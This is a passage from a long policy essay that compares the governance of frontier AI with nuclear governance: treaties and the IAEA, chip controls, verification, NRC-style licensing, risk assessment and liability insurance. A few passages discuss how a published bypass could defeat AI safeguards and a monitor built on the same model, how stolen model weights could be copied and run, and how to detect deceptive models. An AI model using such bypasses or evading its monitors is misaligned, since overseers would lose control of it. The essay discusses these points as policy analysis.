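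These inspections are part of a bargain set out in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to pursue disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

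In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade. Nine have it today. LaRoche and Panda, in an essay summarized by Digi24, doubt that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves most of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early programs in response to American pressure and security guarantees. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programs. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. The treaty was much less effective against determined governments that could withstand outside pressure, such as Pakistan's. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would start without the alliances and threats that helped the IAEA succeed.

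### Advanced chips in the place of uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical and come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent.

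A rough calculation shows why chips are a promising target. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as large as any Epoch AI had identified, would need about 145,000 such chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 200 megawatts, which is difficult to hide.

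Regulators could try to define a "significant quantity" of chips. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the number of chips needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. The table returns to the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with the requirement falling threefold each year:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
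| Plutonium that the IAEA counts as significant | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Chips needed to train the model in 100 days | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |

Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller facilities or accept monitoring only the newest models.

Export controls are the main existing attempt to restrict chips. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. AI Frontiers compares nuclear control to an export cartel, which works only while buyers have no other source. Chips meet that condition less well than plutonium does, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. The article concludes that export controls delay the spread of AI but do not stop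 it. Supporters could accept this and still favor the controls, since even a delay helps defenders.

### Missing plutonium and a copied model

If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store that inspectors monitor, the next measurement will show a shortage, and a broken seal or a camera may reveal the theft sooner. The thief still needs explosives, equipment and skill to turn the metal into a weapon. In the meantime, the police can search for it with radiation detectors. If they recover all 8 kilograms, the danger from that theft is over.

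If the thief copied the weights of a frontier model instead, the original would still be in place, and an inspector who checked the developer's stock would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and could be copied in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Only network records or other security systems could expose the theft. If the police seized the thief's computer, they could not know whether another copy existed.

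Chip controls would not help much at this stage. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold the file, and a dozen or so could run it. An inspection system that tracks clusters of thousands of chips would miss them. The thief would have a working model almost immediately and could run attacks cheaply, as the British hacking tests showed.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Chip controls may therefore work well against a government that wants to train its own frontier model, but badly against anyone who already has a copy of one. The useful measures against that danger are security at the developer and limits on what it releases.

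### Other differences that affect a treaty

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Material leaves measurable traces | Large data centers are visible; weights are not |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Civilian value | Mostly electricity and medicine | Uses in almost every industry |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
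| Agreement on the danger | Broad after 1945 | World leaders disagree |
| A defining disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None |

Restricting AI is expensive because it has so many civilian uses. A country can do without nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, but doing without advanced computing would cause serious economic harm. Because access is so valuable, countries could also be willing to accept rules in exchange for it. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024), which Hatz also reviews, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold chips from countries that stay outside. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has similarly proposed that only countries with adequate domestic rules should have powerful chips. Both plans follow the NPT in offering access in return for restraint, and they share its main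 political weakness, which is that it divides the world into members with privileges and everyone else.

Treaties bind governments, so a government that signed one on AI would also need domestic laws to control the private companies that own the technology. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home the harder and more urgent task. The United States could hardly promise to limit training runs that its officials had no power to inspect.

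Governments also disagree about whether AI poses a serious danger. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that a race to cut corners on safety could one day end in a "gigantic disaster". The same week, President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Industry leaders disagree too. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from other executives' calls for a slowdown.

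Hiroshima ended most doubt about what a nuclear bomb could do. LaRoche and Panda think the AI break-ins of 2026 are unlikely to create the same lasting political pressure as Hiroshima, because they were remote from most people's lives and did little damage. They add that waiting for a worse event would be too dangerous. Even after Hiroshima, the IAEA took 12 years to begin work, and the NPT took almost 25 to come into effect. If AI hacking ability continued to double every four months, it would double 36 times in 12 years. The trend probably won't last that long, but negotiators working at that pace would still be writing rules for systems that did not exist when they started.

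### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting the technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a new UN commission. The plan drew on an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An international authority would control uranium and other raw materials everywhere, and it alone would carry out dangerous nuclear activities, such as producing plutonium. Baruch added that violators should be punished and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would eventually stop making bombs and give up those it had.

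The order of these steps was a major problem. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and forgo its own bomb while the United States still had a stockpile. Soviet diplomats proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

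In their history of the plan, which Hatz summarizes, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame its failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasize that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These researchers think the NPT succeeded two decades later because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

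A treaty that froze today's distribution of chips could easily look to China like another Baruch Plan. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" to preserve their technological power, as CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023) reported. American negotiators would probably have to offer terms that limited American and Chinese companies at the same time. Officials in Washington would be hard to persuade, because they worry about losing the lead.

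Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the fact that powerful people seriously discussed giving up a decisive weapon between 1944 and 1951, which would have seemed naive a few years earlier. A crisis can briefly make such proposals politically possible. But it is uncertain whether a fairer plan would have succeeded, since the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and distrusted any inspection of its territory.

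### Whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks a country's civilian programs to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons. Arms control treaties let rival governments check whether the other side is keeping to agreed limits. Some of these treaties involve highly intrusive verification, such as the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Others rely on monitoring from a distance, such as the network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

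An agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs would be arms control, but it might borrow the IAEA's accounting. It could work like this:

1. Both countries declare every data center above a certain size.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records.
3. Satellites search for undeclared sites by looking for large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.
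4. Inspectors examine computing records to confirm that no site exceeded the limit on training.

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, also in Hatz's review, gives this approach some support. Baker concludes that if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance, the problems could become about as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. The first three steps have fairly close nuclear precedents, but the last is harder because the same chips can be used to train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Hickey (2024) draws a related lesson from the INF Treaty, that inspectors need a technical way to distinguish what an agreement permits from what it forbids.

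Computing records could also reveal trade secrets or military work. Ding (2024) found that American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspectors would need tools that confirm the size of a training run without revealing what the model was learning.

Afina and Lewis reject the whole approach because they think safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, since software is intangible and open models are spreading. AI Frontiers adds that cheaper substitutes may satisfy most businesses, criminals and armies, so controlling the best chips would not control the important uses of AI. These objections are stronger against an agreement to contain finished models than against Baker's proposal, which concerns the large data centers needed to train new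 ones. A verified limit on the largest training runs looks feasible for some years, though it would do little about models people had already copied and would become harder to enforce as training needed fewer chips.

Undeclared sites would worry both sides even if the declared ones passed every inspection. In the late 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to this, and it can test suspicious sites for traces of uranium or plutonium. AI inspectors would have no comparable chemical evidence. They could look for unexplained electricity use or chip purchases, but a country might hide a modest facility among ordinary data centers.

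Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure nuclear explosions, and these joint experiments helped bring a stalled treaty into force two years later. Engineers from rival countries could similarly test methods for counting chips jointly before their governments agree on any limit.

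### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and 16 other countries asked UN members to consider a new international institution for frontier AI. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models crossed capability thresholds. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that on the same day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The proposal comes closest to an IAEA for AI, but it asks governments only to explore the idea.

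The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they promised:

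- **Testing:** Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for assessing models, with attention to hacking, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. They will put results that are not sensitive in a public repository.
- **Warnings:** Signatories will improve early alerts about serious incidents, and governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
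- **Duties:** Developers will disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and maintain ways to interrupt their systems. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

The testing framework might eventually give governments a shared measure of danger, which they currently lack. A common alert system could also have warned Australia sooner about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. But the Paris Call creates no inspectorate and does not limit what anyone may build, so it is closer to the hotlines and notifications of the Cold War than to the NPT.

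The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US treasury secretary did attend the meeting. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says he supports everything in the text but expects it to fail without regulators to enforce it. As with the White House accord, voluntary promises could prepare the way for binding ones, but that is less likely while the two leading AI powers have not signed.

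On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on UN members to create a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with credible independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent supervision, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. His term ends this month, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. The timetable is very short compared with nuclear negotiations, though safety standards and risk assessments are easier to agree on than inspections.

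Critics of the nuclear model tend to prefer these more modest functions. Afina and Lewis recommended an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assembles scientific evidence and has no power to inspect. In 2025 the UN set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and its preliminary report in July 2026 warned of destructive uses of the technology and problems controlling it. Such a panel cannot stop a dangerous project, but it could help reduce the disagreement about risk that now makes a treaty so unlikely.

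Britain and Canada have agreed to exchange information on frontier capabilities and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Close allies can do this without much risk, but the United States and China would have to do it as rivals, as the American and Soviet scientists did in 1988.

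## Licensing AI like nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies

Senator Welch's 2023 comparison of AI with nuclear power plants avoids most of the problems of a treaty. American law requires a company to convince the regulator that a nuclear plant is safe enough before building or running it. How well this approach would work for AI depends largely on whether developers could supply similar proof of safety.

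### How an American reactor gets its license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and operate commercial reactors. According to Third Way, a policy organization, 98 percent of the plants now running went through a two-step process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the main stages:

1. The company submits a safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and works through hypothetical accidents.
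2. NRC staff check the report against the regulations, including those on earthquakes and emergency plans. An independent committee of reactor safety experts gives its own opinion.
3. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing. The NRC can then issue a construction permit.
4. The company applies for an operating license with a final safety report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires technical specifications, which set the plant's safety limits.
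5. After the plant opens, resident inspectors report problems to the operator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers enforcement if they are serious enough.

Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a single license to build and operate a reactor, but it may not start the reactor until the NRC has verified a list of tests. The legal standard, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) quotes, is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which does not require proof that an accident is impossible.

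A similar process for AI could require one license before a large training run and another before anyone used the model. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would review a model only before its release.

### Estimating the chance of an accident

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it from smaller, more common failures. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, starts with an event such as a plant losing its connection to the electricity grid and follows each way it could develop.

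A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the main pumps need power. Suppose that a plant loses its grid connection once in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. Its diesel generators fail to start 1 time in 500. A backup pump that runs on the reactor's own steam fails 1 time in 20. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that workers cannot restore power before the core overheats. These invented figures give the following event tree:

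| After the grid connection fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diesels start | 0.04 × 0.998 | about 0.04 | Safe |
| The diesels fail, but the steam pump works | 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.95 | 0.000076 | Safe |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.0000036 | Safe |
| Both fail, and power returns too late | 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0000004 | Core damage |

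The last path would occur about once in 2.5 million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the total for a reactor design should be below one in 10,000 years of operation. This path would account for 0.4 percent of that limit. If all 94 operating American reactors were exactly at the limit, the country could expect core damage about once a century. Core damage does not always harm the public, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. A separate NRC goal therefore limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face.

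Multiplying the figures is valid only if the failures are independent. A flood that disabled the diesels, the pump and the power line together once every 5,000 years would by itself cause core damage at twice the target rate. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

### What an AI developer would have to prove

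Wasil and colleagues want the same burden of proof for high-risk AI. Regulators would list the catastrophes they want to prevent and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that their work stays below those limits. The suggested limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

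The figures are only illustrations and, unlike the reactor target, don't specify a period of time. If the limit applied to each model each year, the combined risk from 30 models over ten years could be about 1 in 330. A legislature would have to decide whether to limit the risk from each model or from the whole industry.

Developers' evidence could include tests of a model's behavior, studies of its internal workings and records of its training. They would also have to show that they could prevent theft, respond to emergencies and maintain a good safety culture. Safety culture may be the easiest part to borrow from nuclear power, since international teams already assess it at reactors by interviewing staff and watching them work.

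Calculating the probabilities would be much harder. For a model that can find software flaws, an event tree would multiply the chances that its safeguards fail to block attackers' requests, that monitoring misses the misuse, and that potential victims' own defenses fail. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances.

Engineers can measure how often a diesel generator fails by starting it many times, and testers can measure an AI safeguard in a similar way. If it blocks all of 300,000 harmful test requests, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 requests. But that estimate applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. Once somebody publishes a reliable bypass, the failure rate for anyone who uses it may be close to 100 percent. Separate safeguards may also fail together. Wording that gets past the model could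 also get past a monitor built on the same model, much as one flood can disable several pumps.

Reactor engineers also have a physical theory that lets them calculate how much heat a core will produce an hour after shutdown, even in an accident that has never happened. No comparable theory predicts a model's behavior from its weights. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing whether developers can distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one when both give identical answers, which would require understanding the models' internal reasoning. In 2024 they acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

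Frontier AI also has no agreed worst case. For very small reactors, the NRC has proposed that a company could assume a "maximum hypothetical accident" and show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). That is roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. The proposal also limits the fuel to 10 metric tons, which limits how much material could escape. The harm a model can do has no such limit, because it depends on how many copies are running and what people ask them to do.

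Regulators could still license models without precise probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands and recording the assumptions behind each estimate. These estimates would be weak evidence that a risk was below 1 in 100,000, but they could show which safeguard mattered most.

Most American reactors got their licenses under older rules that mostly prescribe engineering features such as backup cooling. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes risk assessment as largely complementary under those rules and central only under Part 53, an optional framework that the NRC approved in March 2026. An AI license could likewise require a developer to keep dangerous tests off the internet and make a model's weights hard to copy. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends similar features. A regulator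 could inspect them without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Well-isolated tests might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Regulators do not yet have the experience to choose the right features. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that governments begin with broad principles, supervise developers closely and write more specific rules as they learn. But developers would be less certain what would satisfy officials, and officials would have more room to favor some companies over others.

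### The objection from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks AI companies have drawn the wrong lesson from nuclear power. Regulators control every part of a nuclear plant, down to the concrete, because small faults can combine into a catastrophe. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she argues that if today's models are the foundation of more dangerous ones, following nuclear practice means strict rules for today's models too. She criticizes Sam Altman for proposing licenses for future systems while complaining that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones.

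Khlaaf nevertheless opposes a general license for AI models. Because these models consist of ordinary software and hardware, she thinks a license could restrict much of computing and reserve the technology for a privileged few. She would instead apply nuclear safety methods to AI in high-risk uses.

The break-ins of 2026 support her point about small failures, because they exposed weaknesses that a more capable model could exploit with worse results. But her argument does not require treating all AI the same. The NRC regulates the concrete used in reactors but not the concrete used in parking garages. Similarly, a government could leave a dentist's chatbot alone and examine everything at a frontier developer that affects safety, including its test environments.

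### Strict liability and shared insurance

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim must show that someone was careless. For "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts impose strict liability: a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Judges consider, among other things, whether a serious risk remains despite such precautions and whether the activity is uncommon. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that training and deploying advanced AI should count as abnormally dangerous. Few companies train frontier models, and nobody can make them reliably safe, but a court might see a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users as an everyday product.

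Congress created a special system for reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because utilities would not enter the business without affordable insurance. The owner of a reactor accepts all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, gives up most legal defenses. In return, the law limits what the industry must pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the layers:

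- **The site's own insurance** pays the first $500 million.
- **All reactor owners together** pay the next $15 billion, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors.
- **A 5 percent surcharge** on those payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
- **Congress** decides whether to provide anything beyond that.

If an accident caused $10 billion in damage, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the payments would take a little over four years. No American accident has yet exceeded the insurers' coverage. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

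*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of nuclear liability rules for AI. The rules would cover events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. An insurance premium would turn an uncertain future loss into a certain cost today, which even an overconfident company would have to take into account.

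Insurers might also act as regulators. The company that insures American reactors inspects them and adds surcharges for poor engineering. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the insurer's ratings correlate with both NRC reports and a largely private industry safety index. Utilities also monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs. Trout thinks AI developers might cooperate similarly if they shared the cost of each other's accidents.

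AI developers would have to share the cost among far fewer companies. If there were ten, each would need to pay about $1.6 billion to match what reactor owners can raise together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much coverage to require. Insurers would also have to set premiums without the failure rates and physical models that help them assess reactors.

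Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that its liability cap subsidizes risk, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. If a similar accident involved three reactors at one American site, the act would limit liability to $47.8 billion, so taxpayers or victims could bear about half of the loss.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would therefore leave victims better off than they are now. Without any cap, premiums might be unaffordable. He also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them reduce their activity.

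Trout's reply works for a small developer but not for a very large one. A $200 billion cap would cut a $1 trillion company's maximum loss by 80 percent. In the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion loss, the company's expected cost would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. To meet Trout's condition, the cap would have to exceed $1 trillion, more than 60 times what the nuclear system can pay. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes the government as insurer of last resort, which would make taxpayers responsible for the largest losses.

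### Did regulation stall nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing can point to the nuclear industry. If regulation made reactors too expensive and utilities burned coal instead, rules meant to prevent accidents may have caused more deaths than they prevented. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of "throttling nuclear power development". He noted that the United States had authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two new ones had entered commercial operation since, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

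NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, defends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by saying it never refused a license to a utility that chose to finish its reactor. But long reviews and changing requirements can make a utility give up before the NRC decides, which weakens that defense. According to the NRC, about 100 plants began the licensing process and never completed it, "for various reasons".

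Studies suggest that regulation was only one cause of the rising cost of building nuclear plants. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, mostly at MIT, broke down the increase using five decades of American data. Indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some of the supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the study does not isolate the full effect of regulation.

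In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen quickly in the United States and more slowly in many other countries, but had fallen in South Korea. Reactors can therefore become cheaper under a licensing system. But critics objected that the study left out interest payments, which are large when construction takes many years, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures.

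Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules.

The evidence that lost nuclear power harms health is stronger. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) multiplied the world's nuclear output from 1971 to 2009 by estimates of deaths from coal and gas pollution per unit of electricity, and concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths. The result depends on assuming that fossil fuels would have replaced nearly all of the reactors.

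Two other studies examined what replaced nuclear plants that closed. After the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down two large nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns, coal plants made up most of the difference. Edson Severnini (2017) found that babies born in the most affected places were about 134 grams lighter on average. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data to estimate how German power plants would have run if the country had kept its reactors after Fukushima. They estimated that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from air pollution deaths.

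These studies measure the harm of having less nuclear power, not how much of the shortfall licensing caused. Even so, they support a serious criticism of any licensing agency, which is that it can overlook the harm its delays cause. The public blames an agency for an accident at a plant it approved, but rarely for pollution from a coal plant that stayed open because a reactor was late. An AI agency could likewise overlook flaws that hospitals could have found with a model still under review. Requiring the agency to publish an estimate of the harm from each delay would help.

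### Recent changes at the NRC

Congress called for more efficient licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025). The 2025 executive order went further and set an 18-month limit on decisions on new reactors. Since then, the NRC has issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. New deadlines for disputed hearings apply to cases announced from December 3, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

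Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC has also proposed to stop requiring companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard it now considers too subjective. The NRC still found no scientific basis for declaring any dose completely safe. A duty to reduce AI risk as far as is reasonable would have the advantage of not requiring anyone to calculate the total risk, but developers could also call it too subjective.

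Faster reviews require capable staff, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC says its reviews remain independent. An AI agency would also struggle to keep capable staff, and it would be competing for them with some of the world's richest companies.

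Even the new pace would be slow for AI. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold during an 18-month review. A model might be far behind the frontier by the time an agency approved it.

### Drugs, aircraft and dangerous pathogens

Drug approval suits AI because the effects of both drugs and AI models are hard to predict. Researchers often cannot tell from a drug's chemistry how it will affect people, so companies test it on small groups before larger ones, and monitoring continues after approval. A developer could similarly give a model to a few vetted users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But unlike patients in a drug trial, some users will try to get around the model's safeguards.

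Aircraft certification fits the way developers copy and update models. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. All copies of a model share the same flaws, so one thorough review could cover millions of copies. A large update would need a new review, as a major design change does in aviation. The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models because an airliner has one main job and engineers know most of the conditions in which it will fly.

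Laboratory rules for dangerous pathogens are the best model for regulating harm that AI could cause before release. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks, even if the laboratories never sell a product. More dangerous organisms require stricter containment, and Anthropic uses a similar scale of safety levels for its models. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Javorsky also considers biotechnology a better guide than nuclear arms. Like a virus, a model can spread by copying after a single escape. The comparison is weaker after release, because laboratories do not distribute pathogens to the public, while AI developers want as many customers as possible.

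A government could combine these approaches, using laboratory-style containment during training and testing, staged trials before release and a new review after each major update. This would suit AI better than copying the NRC, though developers might have to satisfy three demanding systems at once.

### Free speech and permission to release a model

Licensing AI models raises a constitutional problem in the United States that licensing reactors does not. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are suspicious of laws that require official permission to speak, known as prior restraints. A licensing requirement for language models could be challenged as a prior restraint because the models produce text and people write code to build them.

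Mark and Scher think speech protection probably differs for each part of the technology. Training code is likely to count as speech because engineers read and discuss it, but weights probably do not, since they instruct a machine and no person can read them as a message. This distinction comes from a 1990s case about an encryption program, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Text that people create with a model is probably their own speech. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions.

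Mark and Scher expect a careful licensing law to survive. Courts would be most lenient if the law did not depend on what a model says. Requiring a test of whether a model can break into a network looks like regulating conduct. But a rule making the model refuse to explain how to make a pathogen targets particular content, so the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. National security can be such an interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflict.

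Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it failed to meet the demanding test for censorship. The opinion that Mark and Scher quote required the harm to be "direct, immediate, and irreparable". A federal court did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The government had clear evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, but it would have much less for a new training method.

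If courts treat an AI license as a restraint on speech, the law will need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge. Broad principles might be too vague, and an 18-month wait for a decision would probably be too long. The government would also have to justify any refusal, whereas reactor licensing and the proposal by Wasil and colleagues require the applicant to prove safety. The burden of proof could decide many cases, because without failure rates or an agreed worst case, neither the developer nor the government could often prove its case.

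## State control of AGI development

Under a license, a private company still builds and owns the model. Some people want the state to have more control over AGI development, because whoever builds AGI first might gain enormous economic and military power. A government can nationalize a company by seizing it, but it can also take control in smaller steps.

### From contracts to full ownership

The mildest form of control is a contract. The government pays for access to models, may help protect the developer from spies, and gets whatever influence it can negotiate. This requires money from Congress and a willing company, but no special legal power. Sam Altman called a close partnership of this kind "super important" in early 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said at the time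 that the company's contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI.

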